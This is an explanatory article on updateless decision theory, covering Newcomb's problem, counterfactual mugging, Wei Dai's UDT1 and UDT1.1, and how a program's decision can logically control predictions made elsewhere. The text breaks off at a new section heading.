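# Updateless decision theory and control through predictions

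## What problem does updateless decision theory address?

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a theory of rational choice. Wei Dai set it out in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the online forum that hosted most of the early discussion of UDT. In more familiar theories, an agent updates its beliefs on what it observes and then picks the act that looks best given those beliefs. An updateless agent instead follows the plan for responding to every possible observation that looked best before it observed anything. It sticks to this plan even when an observation shows that doing so will only lose it money. Most of the cases that make this seem sensible or absurd involve someone who predicts what the agent will do.

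### Expected utility, updating and policies

Decision theorists express how much an agent wants an outcome as a number, the outcome's utility. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent performs the act. For simplicity, we assume that a dollar is worth one unit of utility.

Suppose an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws a ball, shows it to the agent and doesn't put it back. The agent then names a colour and wins $9 if the next ball is that colour. Before the first draw, the agent thinks red and white are equally likely on either draw. The probabilities an agent holds before taking any observation into account are its prior. The first ball turns out to be red, which leaves four red balls and five white ones, so the agent raises its probability that the next ball is white from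 1/2 to 5/9. This revision is called updating, and in making it the agent stops considering every sequence of draws that begins with a white ball. Naming white is now worth 5/9 × $9 = $5, and naming red is worth $4.

The agent could have decided what to do before the first draw by comparing policies. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and this game has four. By the prior, always naming red is worth $4.50, and so is always naming white. Naming the colour just seen is worth $4, and naming the other colour is worth $5. The last policy is best, and after a red ball it prescribes white, which is what the updating agent chose. Dai's post uses the same urn, with a different scoring rule, to show that an agent can reproduce the effects of updating without updating. Judgement before the observation (ex ante) and judgement after it (ex post) agree here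 because what the agent does after a red ball makes no difference to how it fares after a white one, a condition that can fail when predictors are involved.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known predictor problem is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. Before the agent chooses, a predictor forecasts the choice. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects the agent to take both. In *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), the predictor has a record of 99% correct forecasts.

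| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. News that the agent had taken one box would make it 99% likely that the box was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. News that it had taken both would make it only 1% likely, so two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, and an EDT agent therefore takes one box.

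Causal decision theory (CDT) is the theory that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. The agent's choice now cannot change whether the box contains the million. If *p* is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

One-boxers point out that they get rich. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can grant, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, that a rational person who saw the problem coming would cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is irrational when the moment arrives. This position is coherent but uncomfortable, because it implies that it can be rational to prepare oneself to act irrationally.

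Yudkowsky and Soares defend a third view, functional decision theory (FDT), which says that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision function wherever anything computes it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one of them giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 should imagine the other's answer changing too. A good predictor contains an accurate model of the agent's reasoning, which is much like the second calculator. An FDT agent that imagines itself taking both boxes therefore also imagines that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty, so it takes only the opaque box.

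EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons, but they disagree about an older puzzle, the smoking lesion. Suppose that a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion isn't based on a prediction of anyone's decision, so FDT treats the correlation as merely statistical. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the puzzle is a poor test, because it requires agents to choose without knowing their own desires, and they advise philosophers to abandon it.

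### Counterfactual mugging

EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem. A few months before Dai's post, Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) described a case where the two theories agree but many readers suspect that both are wrong. The predictor in this case is Omega, which the earlier post *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* presents as a superintelligence from another galaxy. Omega is perfectly honest and can work out what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

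Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. Omega turns up, explains the whole arrangement and asks for the money. (In Dai's version the coin is the other way round and heads is the losing side, which changes only the labels.)

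Before the toss the comparison is easy. For an agent whose policy is to pay when asked, the prior gives

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950.

An agent whose policy is to refuse neither pays nor receives money, however the coin lands, so its expected gain is $0. Before the coin flip, the policy of paying is therefore better by $4,950 in expectation.

After the toss, the agent has seen tails and updated, so it assigns the heads branch probability zero. Paying is now worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. A CDT agent refuses because handing over the money has no good effects. An EDT agent also refuses. In Newcomb's problem, its choice was evidence about a box it could not see into, but here it already knows how the coin landed, so paying is evidence only that it is $100 poorer. The difference between causal and evidential reasoning therefore doesn't matter here. Both agents update before evaluating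 their acts, and the update removes the only branch in which a willingness to pay earns anything.

Nesov specified the problem to rule out easy reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. The coin is deterministic, and even if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, it lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, so there aren't many near-copies of the agent receiving $10,000 in other branches. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an agent who expects the game to recur should pay, because paying raises its chance of $10,000 in the next round. Even CDT seems to favour payment in that version. An agent might also suspect that it is the simulation Omega runs to make its forecast. If it takes this possibility seriously, it may pay on causal or evidential grounds,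 as LessWrong's article on UDT notes, so the standard case has to exclude it.

One reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday version. A promoter comes to a house with the last two of a hundred $100 lottery tickets, one of which must win $10,000. The owner is out, so a friend buys a ticket on the owner's behalf. It loses, and the friend asks for his $100 back. The reader asked whether the friend was mugging the owner or should get the money. Some who replied thought the owner should pay, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when the friend bought it. Others objected that friendship gives the owner reasons to pay that don't apply to Omega, and that nothing in the story makes the friend's willingness to hand over a prize depend on whether the owner would have repaid him for a loss. These objections are fair, and they show how many everyday reasons for paying Nesov had to remove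 to isolate his question.

### An agent that would tie its own hands

Counterfactual mugging exposes what economists call dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if, in some cases, it would strictly prefer, given an early chance to commit itself, a different choice from the one it will make when the time comes. The usual human example is impatience. Someone may prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but when the year is up, prefer $100 now to $200 next week. Changing how the person discounts future rewards would remove that inconsistency. The inconsistency in counterfactual mugging comes from updating, so changing the discount rate would not remove it.

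Nesov describes a commitment that an agent would want to make. If it had known of the game in advance, it could have signed a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it ever refuses to give Omega the $100. It would then pay on tails, since $100 is less than $1,000. The contract raises the value of the gamble from nothing to $4,950, so an agent who cares only about money should be willing to spend nearly that much to give up its freedom to refuse, which it would otherwise certainly use.

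When the agent would sign depends on its decision theory. In LessWrong's article, Omega copies the agent at some moment, say by a detailed scan, and runs the copy to get its prediction. A CDT agent signs before the scan, because its signature will then causally affect what the copy does. Between the scan and the announcement of the result, it declines because it can no longer causally affect the copy. If an EDT agent believes its choice is correlated with the copy's, it signs at any time until it learns how the coin landed, and refuses after that.

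The same reversal occurs in Newcomb's problem, where a CDT agent would gladly sign a contract that bound it to take one box, if it were offered the contract before the prediction was made. The predictor doesn't have to be a superintelligence. Suppose Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her, and he steals a little anyway. Revenge would now take effort and gain her nothing, so as a CDT agent she does nothing. Bob could predict this. If Alice were someone who reliably followed through, he probably wouldn't have stolen from her, and she would seldom have to carry out her threats.

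Some causal decision theorists accept all this. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as philosophers who hold that inconsistency over time can be rational, but doubt that a theory can be the right account of rationality if it advises its followers to abandon it at the first opportunity. The central dispute about UDT is still whether an agent's earlier standpoint has any authority over its later one. Contracts are a poor remedy because they cost money and require the agent to foresee what it will face, whereas the victim of the mugging first hears of the game after the coin has landed. An updateless agent needs no contract because it behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have wanted to make. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes an agent doing this in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The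 agent never committed itself to anything, but it realises that it would have liked to and acts on the commitment anyway.

### Where the theory came from

The idea had forerunners. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai sent an early sketch to a mailing list in March 2006, and in May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran blogged about a protocol by Joshua von Korff that takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem. Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009, and Dai's post followed on 13 August. Dai said he wrote it partly because Yudkowsky had been talking about his own timeless decision theory (TDT) but seemed unlikely to publish it soon. Dai's proposal got the name "updateless" only later. In February 2010 Dai revised the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy at once instead of choosing each action separately.

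An agent following TDT, which Yudkowsky described in a 2010 paper, decides as though it were choosing the logical output of its own algorithm. In Newcomb's problem, as the Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* explains, the agent adds that output to its causal model as a fact that influences both the forecast and the act. This is enough to make it one-box. In a one-off counterfactual mugging, an agent following Dai's theory pays, but it is much less clear what a TDT agent should do, and the LessWrong Wiki calls TDT's answer undefined.

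FDT shares this updateless feature. Yudkowsky and Soares published FDT in 2017 and acknowledged Dai's post as one of its forerunners. When an FDT agent observes something, it considers what its decision function should output given that observation as input, rather than discarding the worlds that conflict with the observation. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes FDT as updatelessness combined with an alternative notion of causality. Dai prefers not to use causal graphs. In his approach, the agent reasons more like an EDT agent, asking what it should expect to be true if its algorithm gives one output or another.

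Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit counts as winning. An updateless agent facing Omega pays the $100 even though it knows that the coin landed tails and that it will never receive the $10,000. This raises the question of why an agent should care about a world it knows it is not in.

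## How does an updateless agent choose?

An updateless agent cares about a world it knows it is not in because its preferences included that world from the start, and no observation removes it. *Towards a New Decision Theory* builds these fixed preferences into the agent's code. This turns a puzzling attitude into a step-by-step procedure, though it doesn't show that anyone ought to have such preferences.

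### Decisions as outputs

Dai invites the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, a program S whose source code the agent can read. The input, X, is a string of bits that records everything the agent remembers and perceives. The output, Y, is another string, which is the decision. Telling the agent to run S would be useless, because nobody has yet said what S should do. Dai therefore asks what would follow if S returned one string rather than another on input X.

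Answering that requires a description of how the world depends on S's output, and Dai describes possible worlds as programs too. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) discusses a simple case, a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical agents. An agent and its exact copy must each cooperate or defect without communicating. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The world program runs S on X to get the agent's move, runs S on X again to get the copy's move, and looks up the payoffs. Both calls return the same move, so the agent gets 2 if S returns "cooperate" and 1 if S returns "defect". A CDT agent treats the copy's move as fixed, like the contents of the box in Newcomb's problem, and defects because that gets it 1 more whatever the copy does.

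Dai uses the term "computational consequences" for the effects of S's output on a program that calls S. One finds them by following the output through the rest of the program. Suppose instead that a different programmer wrote the copy's code, S′, which looks nothing like S but gives the same output on every input. The world program now calls S only once, but if S returns "defect" on X, S′ must too, so the agent's output settles both moves. Dai calls effects of this more general kind logical consequences. They can also arise when S′ is less closely related to S, for example when it returns only the first bit of S's output or agrees with S on only some inputs.

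### Worlds, weights and mathematical intuition

An agent rarely knows which program describes its world. Dai therefore gives S a list of world programs, P₁, P₂ and so on, containing every world the agent cares about. Each program has an execution history, a complete record of what happens when it runs. The agent's utility function assigns a number to a whole sequence of histories, one for each program, so the agent's wishes about one world can depend on what happens in another. If its wishes about each world don't depend on the others, they reduce to a weight for each program and a utility for each program's possible histories.

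These weights serve as the agent's prior, whatever their source. They are part of the agent's preferences, so receiving an input doesn't change them. Dai assumes that someone has already translated the agent's preferences about the physical universe into preferences about how programs run. He calls doing this faithfully a major open problem.

The agent also needs to know how its worlds would run. It can't simply run their source code, because the programs can be far too long and they contain the agent's own decision, which it hasn't made yet. Dai supposes that S can consult a subroutine he calls "mathematical intuition". Given a possible output, the subroutine assigns a probability to every sequence of histories that might result. These probabilities express logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from known facts, such as the value of a distant digit of pi. They are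 separate from the prior weights, which set how much each world counts.

On receiving X, the agent calculates a total for each possible output. It multiplies the utility of each sequence of histories by the probability its mathematical intuition assigns to that sequence given that output, then adds up the results. It returns the output with the highest total. Dai presents this as a brute-force search only for simplicity. He also treats expected utility as a placeholder until someone works out the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

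### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, with heads as the losing side. His program takes the result of the coin toss as input and does the following:

1. It sets the agent's balance to $100.
2. If the coin is heads, it runs S on the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the balance falls by $100.
3. If the coin is tails, it runs a function called Omega_Predict, which receives S and the input "heads". If this function returns "give $100", the balance rises by $10,000.

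The agent gives equal weight to the run with heads and the run with tails. Suppose its input is "heads", so Omega is asking for the money. Step 2 is easy to evaluate because the program calls S directly. The agent ends with $0 if it pays and $100 if it refuses.

The predictor enters the calculation at step 3. In the tails run nobody asks the agent for anything, and the program only calls Omega_Predict to predict what S would return on "heads". Dai leaves the contents of that function blank. The agent has to use its mathematical intuition to examine the function and estimate how its result varies with S's output. If the predictor is perfect, the function's result always matches what S returns on "heads".

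| Output on "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying is better by $4,950, the same margin as in the calculation before the toss, since the starting balance adds $100 to both policies.

Paying can be the better choice even if the predictor is imperfect. Let *q* be the probability that Omega_Predict returns "give $100" if S does, and let *r* be the probability that it returns "give $100" if S refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000*q* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*r*, so the agent pays whenever *q* − *r* is greater than 0.01. A predictor that returns "give $100" for 52% of payers and 50% of refusers is accurate enough. If Omega_Predict's output doesn't depend on what S does, *q* equals *r*, and paying loses $50 on average. An updateless agent therefore pays only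 if it thinks its output makes enough of a difference to the forecast.

### What replaces updating

The agent doesn't revise its probabilities in light of the input at any step of this procedure. It may still find that some of its world programs neither call S on X nor depend logically on what S returns for X. It can leave these programs out of the comparison because they run the same way whatever it decides now.

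Suppose the agent also cares about a third world, in which Omega never turns up and the agent simply keeps its $100. Give this world half the total weight, and give the heads and tails worlds a quarter each. With a perfect predictor, paying is now worth

¼ × $0 + ¼ × $10,100 + ½ × $100 = $2,575,

and refusing is worth $100. The third world contributes $50 to both totals. Leaving it out gives $2,525 and $50, and paying is still ahead by $2,475. An agent that updated on Omega's arrival would set the third world's probability to zero and then double the other two weights so that they add up to one. That doubles every difference, but it can't change which option comes out ahead. In a case like this, updating is just a tidy way of ignoring what makes no difference.

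Updating on heads as well would remove the tails world, and that does change the answer. The tails world conflicts with what the agent has seen, but what happens there depends on what S returns on "heads", so Dai's agent keeps it in the calculation. Such an agent uses an observation to identify which input it is choosing an output for, and still considers every world that output can affect.

### The urn again

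Dai's version of the urn, with the same five red and five white balls, shows how this procedure produces ordinary Bayesian answers. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. A prediction of 1/2 scores −1, and giving a small probability to the colour drawn scores much lower.

The world program takes a number from 1 to 3,628,800, one for each order in which ten balls can leave an urn. All the orders have equal weight. At each draw, the program runs S on the list of colours drawn so far.

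Consider what S should return after a single red ball. Half of the orders, 1,814,400 of them, begin with red, so in these the program runs S on that history. The others begin with white. Nothing in them depends on what S would say after red, and the agent can ignore them. Among the orders that begin with red, the next ball is red in 806,400 and white in 1,008,000. If S returns *p*, it scores log₂ *p* in each order where the next ball is red and log₂ (1 − *p*) in each order where it is white. The total is highest when

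*p* = 806,400 ÷ 1,814,400 = 4/9.

A Bayesian who had seen one red ball would give the same answer, since four of the remaining nine balls are red. The same reasoning works for every history and always gives the share of the remaining balls that are red. In Dai's sample run, the first seven balls are red, red, white, white, red, red and red. S's probabilities of red for those draws are 1/2, 4/9, 3/8, 3/7, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/4. Only white balls remain after that, so S gives red a probability of zero for the last three draws.

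Soares and Fallenstein likewise say that conditioning on what one observes is usually the best policy. They add that an agent that selects policies can always choose to act on its updated beliefs, but an agent that updates first can't always do what it would have done by selecting a policy.

### Two copies who must disagree

Dai suggests two ways for S to find its predictions in the urn problem. It can deduce the best answer, or it can generate many random functions from histories to predictions and see which does best on average. The random search compares whole policies, although Dai's official procedure chooses only the output for the current input. He had assumed that choosing the best output each time would produce the best policy. In 2010, he gave an apparent counterexample in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

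Omega copies an agent and tells one copy that it is number 1 and the other that it is number 2. Each must choose option A or option B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one. Both care about their total winnings.

Copy 1 runs Dai's 2009 procedure to work out what would follow from returning A on the input "1". That depends on what S returns on "2", and nothing in the problem favours A over B for either number. If its mathematical intuition treats the options symmetrically, it might give the other copy a 50% chance of each, so that A and B both have an expected total payoff of $10. The agent must then break the tie, for example by taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. But the other copy has the same code and breaks its tie the same way, so both choose A and get nothing. Expecting the other copy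 to match its choice doesn't help either, because both options then look worthless and tie again.

Dai's fix is to make the agent choose a policy, which is a mapping from inputs to outputs. The agent works out the consequences of every possible mapping without considering the input it received, and picks the best one. It then looks up what that mapping prescribes for its input.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Total for both copies |
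|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two policies tie for best, but this does no harm because both copies make the same comparison and break the tie the same way. If their rule picks the policy in the second row, copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and they collect their $20. This depends on the copies having the same source code and preferences, which is the case where Dai calls the repair straightforward. Dai named the original theory UDT1 and the repaired one UDT1.1.

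UDT1 can choose badly even when one policy is plainly the best, so a better way of breaking ties would not fix it. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it a choice between $10 and $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ. The agent should take $20 whatever it sees. But suppose it sees heads and believes that, whatever it does now, it would choose $10 on tails with probability *r*. Choosing $10 is then worth 10*r* and choosing $20 is worth 20(1 − *r*), so a UDT1 agent chooses $10 if *r* is above 2/3. If it has the same expectation about heads when it sees tails, it chooses $10 there too, and its expectation turns out to be correct. UDT1.1 compares the policies directly and takes the $20.

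In game theory terms, this trap is a Nash equilibrium between two players with the same goals, the agent after heads and the agent after tails. It is an equilibrium because, if each expects the other to choose $10, neither can gain by switching alone. Shared goals don't guarantee that players will reach the best equilibrium. UDT1.1 reaches it because it evaluates a change to both choices at once.

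### The value of a policy

Tyrrell McAllister wrote out both versions of the theory in mathematical notation. For UDT1.1, McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the expected utility of a policy *f* as

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) U(*E*), summed over every *E*.

The terms have the following meanings.

- *f* is a policy, written as a function from inputs to outputs.
- *E* is a sequence of execution histories, one for each world program on the agent's list.
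- M(*f*, *E*) is the probability, according to the agent's mathematical intuition, that the programs would run as *E* describes if the agent implemented *f*. For any given *f*, these probabilities add up to one.
- U(*E*) is the utility of that whole sequence of histories.

The agent finds the policy *f*\* with the highest value, and when it receives X, it returns *f*\*(X). In the UDT1 formula, M takes an input and a single output instead of *f*, and the agent repeats the calculation for each input it receives.

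In counterfactual mugging, each sequence *E* consists of a balance after heads and a balance after tails. Since the two worlds have equal weight, U(*E*) is the average of the balances. Suppose Omega's predictions are right 99% of the time, both for agents who pay and for agents who refuse.

| *E*: balance after heads, after tails | U(*E*) | M(pay, *E*) | M(refuse, *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0, $10,100 | 5,050 | 0.99 | 0 |
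| $0, $100 | 50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| $100, $10,100 | 5,100 | 0 | 0.01 |
| $100, $100 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |

The policy of paying is worth 0.99 × 5,050 + 0.01 × 50 = 5,000. The policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × 5,100 + 0.99 × 100 = 150.

The formula contains no observations, so the agent could do the whole calculation before receiving any input and get the same result as it would afterwards. Its ranking of policies therefore never changes. As McAllister points out, an agent that remembers *f*\* never needs to calculate an expected utility again. An earlier comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed a similar agent. It works out what its creator, given unlimited time and computing power, would have entered for each input in a giant table of best outputs, and returns the entry for the input it received. Such an agent pays Omega, because its creator would have wanted it to when writing the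 code.

The formula defines the best policy, but finding it by comparing every policy is feasible only for the smallest problems. With two inputs and two possible outputs for each, there are four policies. An agent that receives ten yes-or-no observations before it acts might face any of 1,024 inputs. With two possible outputs for each, it has 2¹⁰²⁴ policies to compare, a number with 309 digits.

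M is a more serious difficulty, because the formula can be made to recommend almost anything with the right choice of M. Even UDT1 can win the two-copies game if its mathematical intuition assigns certainty from the start to copy 1 returning A and copy 2 returning B. Copy 1 then calculates that A brings $20 and B brings nothing, copy 2 calculates the reverse, and both are right. But whoever wrote that intuition had already solved the problem and built in the answer. UDT1.1 relies much less on a built-in answer here, since a mathematical intuition that can apply the payoff rules will find the answer once it is given both copies' outputs.

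Soares and Fallenstein separate two ideas in Dai's theory, which correspond to different parts of the formula. The first is choosing among policies. The second, which FDT shares, is supposing that the algorithm itself has a different output, which M represents. An agent could adopt only policy selection and use ordinary causal effects for M. It would still defect against its exact copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it observes nothing in that game, so choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act.

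Supposing a different output is hard to make precise. A deterministic program returns only one output on a given input, so for every other output M has to estimate what would follow if a false statement were true. The agent also can't find out what it will do before doing the calculation, because the calculation is how it decides. LessWrong describes the agent as modelling itself as an algorithm and forming probabilities about its own behaviour, much as people know that they are unlikely to walk into a wall. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein examined two partial attempts to formalise this kind of reasoning and concluded that no fully satisfactory account yet existed.

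## How can a decision control a prediction made elsewhere?

In Dai's procedure, the agent's mathematical intuition has to estimate how a distant prediction varies with an output the agent hasn't chosen yet. *Controlling Constant Programs* (Nesov, 2010) explains what this could mean when the agent and its world are both fixed programs. An ordinary control problem has a variable the agent can set, such as the angle of a steering wheel, and a rule for how the outcome depends on it. Nesov's agent is given neither, because it faces a constant program, which takes no parameters and returns a result determined by its code alone.

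### Three programs for Newcomb's problem

Let agent() be a program that returns 1 to take only the opaque box and 2 to take both. Nesov starts from world(), a program for Newcomb's problem written by Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor. The program puts $1,000 in the transparent box. It then runs agent() and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box unless the result is 2. Finally, it runs agent() again to determine which boxes the agent takes, and returns the winnings.

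A programmer could replace each of the two calls to agent(), which may look like control variables, with the function's full text. The result would be one long program in which no single element stands for the agent's choice.

In world2(), a different program called agent2() makes the forecast. It returns the same number as agent(), but its code may look nothing like the agent's. An agent that searched world2() for its own code would find it only at the step where it takes the boxes. It would conclude that it controls which boxes it takes but not what they contain, so it would take both.

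This mistake is more tempting in world3(). The problem is the same as in world2(), but the program has a parameter named "action", which receives whatever agent() returns, while agent2() still makes the prediction. The notation draws attention to the parameter and away from the prediction.

| Program | Source of the forecast | Source of the act |
|---|---|---|
| world() | agent() | agent() |
| world2() | agent2() | agent() |
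| world3(action) | agent2() | the parameter, which agent() supplies |

To fix this, Nesov substitutes agent() for the parameter, which turns world3() back into world2(), and then discards the record of where the substitution was made. The agent has to work out for itself how the winnings depend on its decision. He calls this dependence ambient control, because the agent controls any fact that follows from facts about its decision, wherever that fact lies, rather than acting on the world from one location. Such a logical dependence holds because of what programs compute or what one can prove about them, and needs no causal path. Nesov counts Dai's theory as an instance of ambient control in which the mathematical intuition searches for these dependences.

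### From proofs to an action

Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010) had already shown that a program can do this search. The agent can read its own source code and the world's. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U", then returns the A from the theorem with the largest U.

In Newcomb's problem it finds two theorems:

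- If agent() = 1, then world() = 1,000,000.
- If agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000.

For world(), the agent can prove both theorems without looking at its own code, because two calls to the same program return the same number. For world2(), it must first prove that agent2() and agent() return the same number, and then the same two theorems follow. The agent returns 1 in both cases. Nesov calls the pair of theorems a moral argument for returning 1, because proving them justifies the action.

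One of these theorems has a false premise, since the agent never returns 2. In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "if agent() = 2, then world() = 7" is just as true. One might expect the agent to prove a great many worthless theorems of this kind.

If the agent's mathematics is consistent and it has room to complete the following proofs, it can't find a second payoff for returning 2. Suppose it proved both that returning 2 yields $1,000 and that returning 2 yields $2,000. Since world() returns only one number, the agent could deduce that it never returns 2. It could then prove that returning 2 yields a billion dollars, because anything follows from a false premise. That would be the highest payoff it had found, so it would return 2, contradicting its proof that it never does. The false alternative therefore looks to the agent like a consistent description of a world in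 which it takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The agent can't prove in advance which action it will take. If it proved that it would return 1, it could deduce that it wouldn't return 2. It could then prove that returning 2 would earn it a billion dollars, because a conditional with a false premise is true, and so it would return 2 after all. Slepnev's agent has the complete source code of itself and its world, and lacks only a proof of its own choice before it chooses.

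### What the agent controls if the output is fixed

Nesov argues that the agent can control what world() returns, even though world() with this agent inside it returns 1,000,000 and could never have returned anything else. A program can determine its output without the agent being able to work out what that output is. The agent usually can't infer whether statements about its own decision are true either, but it can make them true or false as it likes. When it makes "agent() = 1" true, it also determines everything that follows from that statement, including what world() returns. The world's code already reflects the decision, but only because it contains the computation that produces the decision, or another that must agree with it.

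A decision controls a prediction, in this sense, by being part of what determines it, without changing it from one value to another. Ordinary control in a deterministic universe works the same way. A driver who turns the wheel to avoid a tree doesn't alter a future in which the car was going to hit it, because the decision was always part of what fixed the future. Nesov applies the same idea to facts that a decision fixes through logic rather than physical causation.

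A commenter on Slepnev's post pointed out a limit of this account. Suppose the search finds that returning 1 yields 5 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. The agent returns 2 and gets 1,000, as the theorem implies. But the argument doesn't show that the agent would have got 5 if it had returned 1, because the agent's action makes the premise true only for the option it takes. The commenter doubted that the claim about returning 1 had any clear meaning outside the algorithm.

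### Four ways to predict an agent

When two physical systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of both "subjunctively depends" on that function. This is the kind of logical dependence that matters in Newcomb's problem, where their predictor might use a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. The decision theories differ on which methods of prediction give the agent any influence.

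If a predictor works by running the agent's code, EDT and FDT both count the agent's decision as influencing the prediction. CDT may count it too, if the agent can't tell whether it is the original or the copy that the predictor is running. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, argues that a person facing such a predictor also exists as a simulation inside it, and should take one box for that reason, with no need for backwards causation. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* uses this idea to make a causal case for one-boxing. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. Let *s* be the agent's probability that it is the simulation, and assume that it cares about the real agent's winnings. Compared with taking both boxes, taking one then gains $1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000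 with probability 1 − *s*, so it is better whenever *s* is more than about 0.1%.

The argument works only if the predictor is a simulator. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* defends this assumption by arguing that an agent could defeat a prediction by basing its choice on any internal process the predictor failed to foresee. But an agent that isn't trying to escape prediction may be much easier to predict.

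A prediction can come from **running a program equivalent to the agent**, as in world2(). *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* uses this case to show where CDT and UDT disagree. (ADT, ambient decision theory, is Nesov's name for the theory that studies ambient control.) The post divides an agent into modules. A Simulator tries to evaluate programs by running them, and a Correlator looks for proofs that two programs return the same value. An Executive divides the computing time between them and picks the best action they find. A CDT agent has no Correlator, and its Simulator can never finish running a copy of the agent, because that copy would have to run another copy, and so on without end. The agent therefore treats the copy's output as an unknown separate from its own output, assigns it some probability, and takes both boxes.

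In the comments, the post's author admits that this CDT agent would take one box in world(), where both calls are to the same function. The agent treats the forecast as someone else's output only when it comes from a function with a different name, even if that function's source code is identical. The agent's choice therefore depends on where it draws the boundary around itself, which is a fragile basis for a theory of rational choice.

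A predictor could read the agent's code and prove that it takes one box without running it, just as one can prove that a program never prints a negative number. If the predictor's methods prove only true statements, it can prove this only if the agent does take one box. EDT and FDT treat this prediction like one from a simulation. A CDT agent can't reason that it might be the simulation, because the predictor doesn't run one.

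**Guessing from coarse traits.** Suppose a predictor has noticed that older people tend to take one box, and it fills the box for anyone over fifty. It may be right more often than not, but it doesn't consider the agent's reasoning. Age is correlated with the choice but doesn't depend on it, like the lesion in the smoking problem, so CDT and FDT agents take both boxes. For an EDT agent that doesn't know its age or how the predictor works, taking one box is evidence of a favorable forecast. Once it knows both, its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast, and it takes both boxes.

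| Method of prediction | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent's code | Influence only if the agent may be the copy | Influence | Influence |
| Runs an equivalent program | No influence | Influence | Influence |
| Proves a fact about the agent | No influence | Influence | Influence |
| Guesses from coarse traits | No influence | Counts unless the agent knows the trait | No influence |

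A success rate doesn't show which of these methods a predictor uses. Suppose two predictors are each right 60% of the time, but one uses a crude model of the agent's reasoning and the other uses the agent's age. An FDT agent facing the crude model values one-boxing at $600,000 and two-boxing at $401,000, so it takes one box, but it takes both boxes if the predictor uses age.

Errors in the model weaken the dependence without destroying it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to a cosmic ray striking a calculator. Someone who sees one calculator display 7,336 can still be fairly sure of what another will display for the same sum. Soares and Fallenstein make a similar point with a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent who makes the same move as the agent 90% of the time. With the payoffs from their game between exact copies, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1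 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. Cooperating is worth more as long as the moves match more than 75% of the time.

### The five-and-ten problem

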